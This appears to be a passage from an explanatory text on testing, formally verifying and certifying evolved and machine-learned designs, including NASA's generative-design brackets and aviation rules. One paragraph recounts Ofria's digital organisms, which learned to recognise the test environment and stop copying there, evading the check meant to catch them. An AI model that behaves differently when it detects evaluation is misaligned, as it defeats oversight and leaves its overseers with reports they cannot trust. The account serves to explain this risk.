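Perturbing every parameter shows whether a design depends on exact values. Gait F in the earlier example would fail this check because it slipped whenever the friction coefficient fell below 0.8. Changing 20 parameters one at a time, up and down, takes 40 runs, but some designs fail only when several change together. Trying every combination of high and low values would take 2²⁰ runs, or about a million, so engineers usually sample combinations at random. Thompson did something similar on hardware when he heated his chip and moved the circuit to another part of it. Like domain randomisation, perturbation in a simulator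 cannot test anything the simulator leaves out.

Random sampling also tends to miss rare failures. If one combination of conditions in 10,000 makes a robot fall, 300 random trials have only a 3% chance of including one. A deliberate search for failures reverses the usual method by fixing the design and varying the floor, the slope and the timing of a push. It gives the highest score to the conditions that come closest to toppling the robot. This can find a weakness much faster, but it doesn't measure how often the weakness will matter in use. The search can also exploit simulator errors to make a sound design fail, so people need to replay each failure and check that it is physically possible.

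The only way to test physics left out of the simulation is to build the machine. A chamber test could determine whether the ST5 antenna met its requirements. For a robot, the team should build several copies, since materials and assembly vary, and compare measurements of them with the simulator's predictions. A robot that works for a different reason than the one predicted may not work on another floor.

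### What clean trials prove

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of its trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A machine with a failure rate of 3/n or more would pass the whole test at most about 5% of the time.

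| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Time at one minute per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Half an hour |
| 300 | 1% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 7 months |

Jakobi's 60 correct turns in the maze therefore support a failure rate below about 5%. For a failure that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is less than one per billion flight hours. Showing this by trials alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

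The rule assumes that the team chose the design before the trials. Suppose a search supplies 100 designs, each of which fails 1% of the time. About five will by luck get through 300 trials without a failure. If the team picks one of those five, it needs a new set of trials to estimate that design's failure rate. It also needs a new set if it changes the design after a failure.

The limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose a robot never falls on dry ground but falls in half its trials on wet leaves. After 300 clean trials on dry ground, the team can say that the failure rate there is under 1%. If a fifth of the robot's work is on wet leaves, it will fail 10% of the time overall, and more trials on dry ground won't reveal this. Trials on one robot in one afternoon also share a battery, floor and temperature, so they are less independent than 300 trials spread over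 several robots and weeks.

A final test is safer if its results never influence the search, because designs can adapt to a test that helps select them. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. When Ofria randomised the inputs, the programs evolved to do only sometimes the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them still passed. He finally tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed any program that was about to copy itself faster than its ancestors.

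### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification can cover every case in a stated range, including combinations that no trial would reach. One method passes whole ranges of numbers through a calculation. Suppose part of a controller sets a motor's torque, in newton-metres, to

u = 3 × max(0, 2x − 1)

where x is a sensor reading between 0 and 1. Then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the larger of that and zero lies between 0 and 1, and u lies between 0 and 3. If the motor can withstand 4 newton-metres, no reading in the range can produce a dangerous command. For a large neural network, this simple method often gives ranges too wide to be useful, so researchers use more elaborate ones.

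The proof covers only the formula, not the hardware. A broken sensor that returns 2 would produce a command of 9 newton-metres, and a faulty motor might deliver more torque than commanded. Proving that a robot will not tip over also requires equations for its body and the floor, and the proof is only as reliable as those equations. For example, somebody could have correctly proved that a twitching creature would reach an impossible speed in Sims's first swimming simulator, because Euler's method did give that result.

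A proof also covers only the property that somebody wrote down. The program that returned an empty list satisfies a requirement that its output be in order, so the specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Proofs are most useful for narrow claims whose assumptions engineers can measure, such as the claim that no command will turn a joint past its limit.

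### NASA's evolved structures

Spacecraft brackets are much simpler to check than walking robots. At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the engineer Ryan McClelland uses commercial software to shape them, and calls the results evolved structures. The name is loose, since the software removes material from a block instead of breeding a population. McClelland (2022), in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, and McClelland (2023), in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, a talk with the same main title, describe the process:

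1. Engineers mark the surfaces and bolt holes that must remain, and the zones that the part must avoid.
2. They enter the loads, material, target mass, safety factor, lowest permitted vibration frequency and manufacturing method.
3. The software fills the permitted space with small cubes and calculates the stress in each.
4. It removes cubes that carry little stress, provided that the chosen manufacturing method can remove them, then checks the requirements and repeats.
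5. It converts the remaining cubes into smooth surfaces and offers several designs. An engineer chooses one and can adjust it by hand.

An early example was a bracket for EXCITE, a telescope that hangs from a balloon and studies planets around other stars. The bracket had to hold a 1.35-kilogram mirror assembly and withstand a vertical load of ten times the assembly's weight, about 132 newtons, when the parachute opened. Its lowest vibration frequency had to be above 100 Hz so that the telescope's cooler would not shake it, and its target mass was 0.2 kilograms.

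| Design | Mass (kg) | Lowest vibration frequency (Hz) | Highest stress (MPa) | Ready to manufacture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, first | 0.59 | 137 | 26.3 | Yes |
| Human, third | 0.27 | 65 | 103 | Only after changes |
| Human, fourth | 0.18 | 108 | 60.7 | No |
| Software, for milling | 0.20 | 147 | 14.8 | Yes |
| Software, for 3D printing | 0.20 | 177 | 11.2 | Yes |

McClelland claims more than a threefold improvement in frequency per kilogram, but this compares the software with the third human design. The fourth human design came much closer, at 600 Hz per kilogram against about 740 and 885 for the software, but it was hard to manufacture. The human designs all came from one senior designer, with McClelland doing the stress analysis. They made four attempts in two days, while the software ran 31 iterations in about an hour. The comparison is good evidence that the software is fast,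 but weaker evidence of how good a bracket a person could design.

Goddard had four versions made, two by milling and two by printing the same shape in different alloys. In vibration tests on three of them, the lowest frequency was within 3% of the prediction. The parts generally failed at loads more than 200% above those predicted, probably because the analysis based each part's predicted strength on the stress at its worst point. Testing also showed that the milled part was significantly stronger than the printed ones, although the analysis had predicted the opposite. McClelland suggests that the data for the printed alloys, which came from manufacturers' data sheets, may have been less accurate.

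Judged only by the number of trials, three successes without a failure would still allow a failure rate as high as 63%. Engineers have much stronger grounds for trusting such a bracket, because the theory of elastic metal accurately predicted the vibration and the measured strength left a wide margin.

People still have to correct the software. According to NASA, it sometimes makes structures too thin, and a person must notice. Engineers must also remember to specify that the path of a light beam stays clear or that there is room for a technician's hands. McClelland warns that wrong requirements produce wrong parts, and that these designs are no more robust than human ones against unplanned loads. Topology optimisation, which removes low-stress material, could make them less robust, because metal that carries little stress under the specified loads might have helped if somebody dropped the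 part.

McClelland nevertheless argues that the process adds no risk and may reduce it, since stresses are lower and fewer errors occur between separate design and analysis teams. That is plausible as long as the usual safeguards stay in place. The process he outlines still includes inspection and qualification, the tests that a part must pass before flight. Printed parts need extra tests, partly because parts of the same design and material can differ in strength between suppliers.

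Goddard now uses the method widely. *Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024) lists the Dragonfly and Mars Sample Return missions among the planned uses, and *Text-to-spaceship* (Holmes) reports more than 60 applications. *The EXoplanet Climate Infrared TElescope (EXCITE)* (2026) reports that the telescope made a test flight on 31 August 2024 and that the team is preparing for a long flight over Antarctica.

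In a newer version that Holmes describes, an engineer discusses the part with an AI agent, which writes the input file. The system then produces the shape, a model for stress analysis and a stress report. NASA's *AI/ML STIG Seminar* (2026) says the work has moved from balloon brackets to full payload designs. If the agent gets a load wrong, both the part and the stress report will contain the mistake, so somebody should check the input file against the mission's requirements and repeat the analysis separately.

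### What regulators ask

Regulators care more about whether a part has been independently checked than about who or what designed it. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, says that an AI tool may need no approval if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without such verification, the tool needs a level of approval that matches the risk. A tool that designs a bracket may therefore need no approval if the bracket goes through the usual analysis and tests.

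A learned controller is harder to approve because its behaviour comes from training, not from written requirements. In ordinary software, testers can check that their tests run every line of code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this check is useless for a neural network, since a single input can exercise every neuron.

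Aviation grades components by the harm their failure could cause, with level A the most serious. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept machine learning only below levels A and B, and only if the system learned from labelled examples before entering service. This excludes controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Applicants must document the training data, test the system on separate data, show that it tolerates small disturbances, and explain its outputs to engineers and pilots. They must also show that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained.

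EASA's June 2026 draft guidance, which was open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. A robot trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator learns from data that its own actions produce, so the simulator and the reward formula would need the kind of scrutiny that EASA applies to a data set. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) offers a framework for building a safety case for such training and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision.

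The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network for recommending cruising altitudes meets the rules. The system is at level D, and the pilot makes the decision. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing and might need repeated certification.

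American and European bodies are also writing a joint standard, which SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish in June 2026. Its planned first version covers only levels C and D and, according to The Air Current, only fixed models trained on labelled examples. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on the development process and wants more attention to the finished system, including its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. This objection matters for evolved designs because a complete record of 1,000 generations of mutations would do little to show whether the winning design is safe.

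Robots on the ground come under different rules. In the European Union, the new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but six high-risk categories need an outside body (Baker McKenzie, 2025). According to the European Parliament, one of these covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) says that makers of self-evolving machinery must also ensure that it logs safety-relevant decisions and lets people intervene. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 adds the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines to the regulation. A walking controller with no safety function may fall outside the high-risk category, and an evolved body with an ordinary controller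 would probably count as an ordinary machine.

Standards for legged robots are still incomplete. DIN's *ISO 18646-5* (2026) lists a standard, published in July, for testing how well these robots walk, but its scope excludes safety tests, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/FDIS 18646-5* (2026). ISO lists the separate safety standard for industrial robots that must actively balance as a committee draft.

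### Must anyone know why it works?

Some engineers hold that a part need only pass its tests. An industry figure quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* would judge a feature by what it does and how that affects safety, whether it runs on a neural network or on conventional software. The evolved antenna supports this view, since nobody needed a reason for each bend once the chamber test had measured the gain. Doctors likewise prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. Tests can also correct a wrong explanation, as one did for the relative strength of the milled and printed brackets.

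Tests cover only the conditions somebody thought of, and choosing those conditions takes some idea of how the design works. Thompson could guess that temperature would affect his circuit. But some of Layzell's oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged, a condition no ordinary test plan would have included.

Other engineers therefore argue that nobody can predict when a machine will stop working unless they know why it works. Ribeiro, of Delft University of Technology, considers controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning harder to certify because their actions depend on many weights in combination. An explanation lets engineers predict how a machine will behave in conditions they have not tested. In a metal bracket that has not begun to yield, stress rises in proportion to load, so engineers can use a test at ten times the assembly's weight to predict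 the stress at eleven times. No such law applies to a learned controller. A robot using one might withstand pushes of 10 and 15 newtons but fall after one of 12.

A convincing explanation can still leave out a crucial factor. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 in a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour, far weaker than its designers had calculated it could withstand. They had treated the wind as a steady sideways push and had not foreseen that it could twist the deck.

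Hand-designed machines do not fully meet the stricter standard either. Engineers measure the strength of aluminium and the friction of rubber rather than deriving them from the behaviour of atoms, and add a safety factor for what they don't know. Many large computer programs are too long for any one person to understand. But engineers deliberately limit how parts interact, so they usually know which conditions each part depends on and where to look if, for example, a gearbox overheats.

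It is more reasonable to require that engineers know what a design depends on, even if nobody can explain why its shape is a good one. The antenna and the bracket meet this requirement because engineers can use reliable equations to predict how they will behave when conditions change. Thompson's circuit does not, since no simulation reproduced its timing. A walking controller falls somewhere in between, because engineers can calculate its response to any sensor reading but cannot predict exactly how the ground will behave. Claims about its safety should therefore extend little beyond the ground and disturbances it has been tested on.

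According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance allows for models that cannot be fully understood, but the agency expects extra safety measures for them. One such measure is a simple, separate program that takes over when a robot leans too far or moves too fast. The program can stop a wheeled robot by cutting the power, but a two-legged robot would fall over without power, so its emergency response needs testing too.
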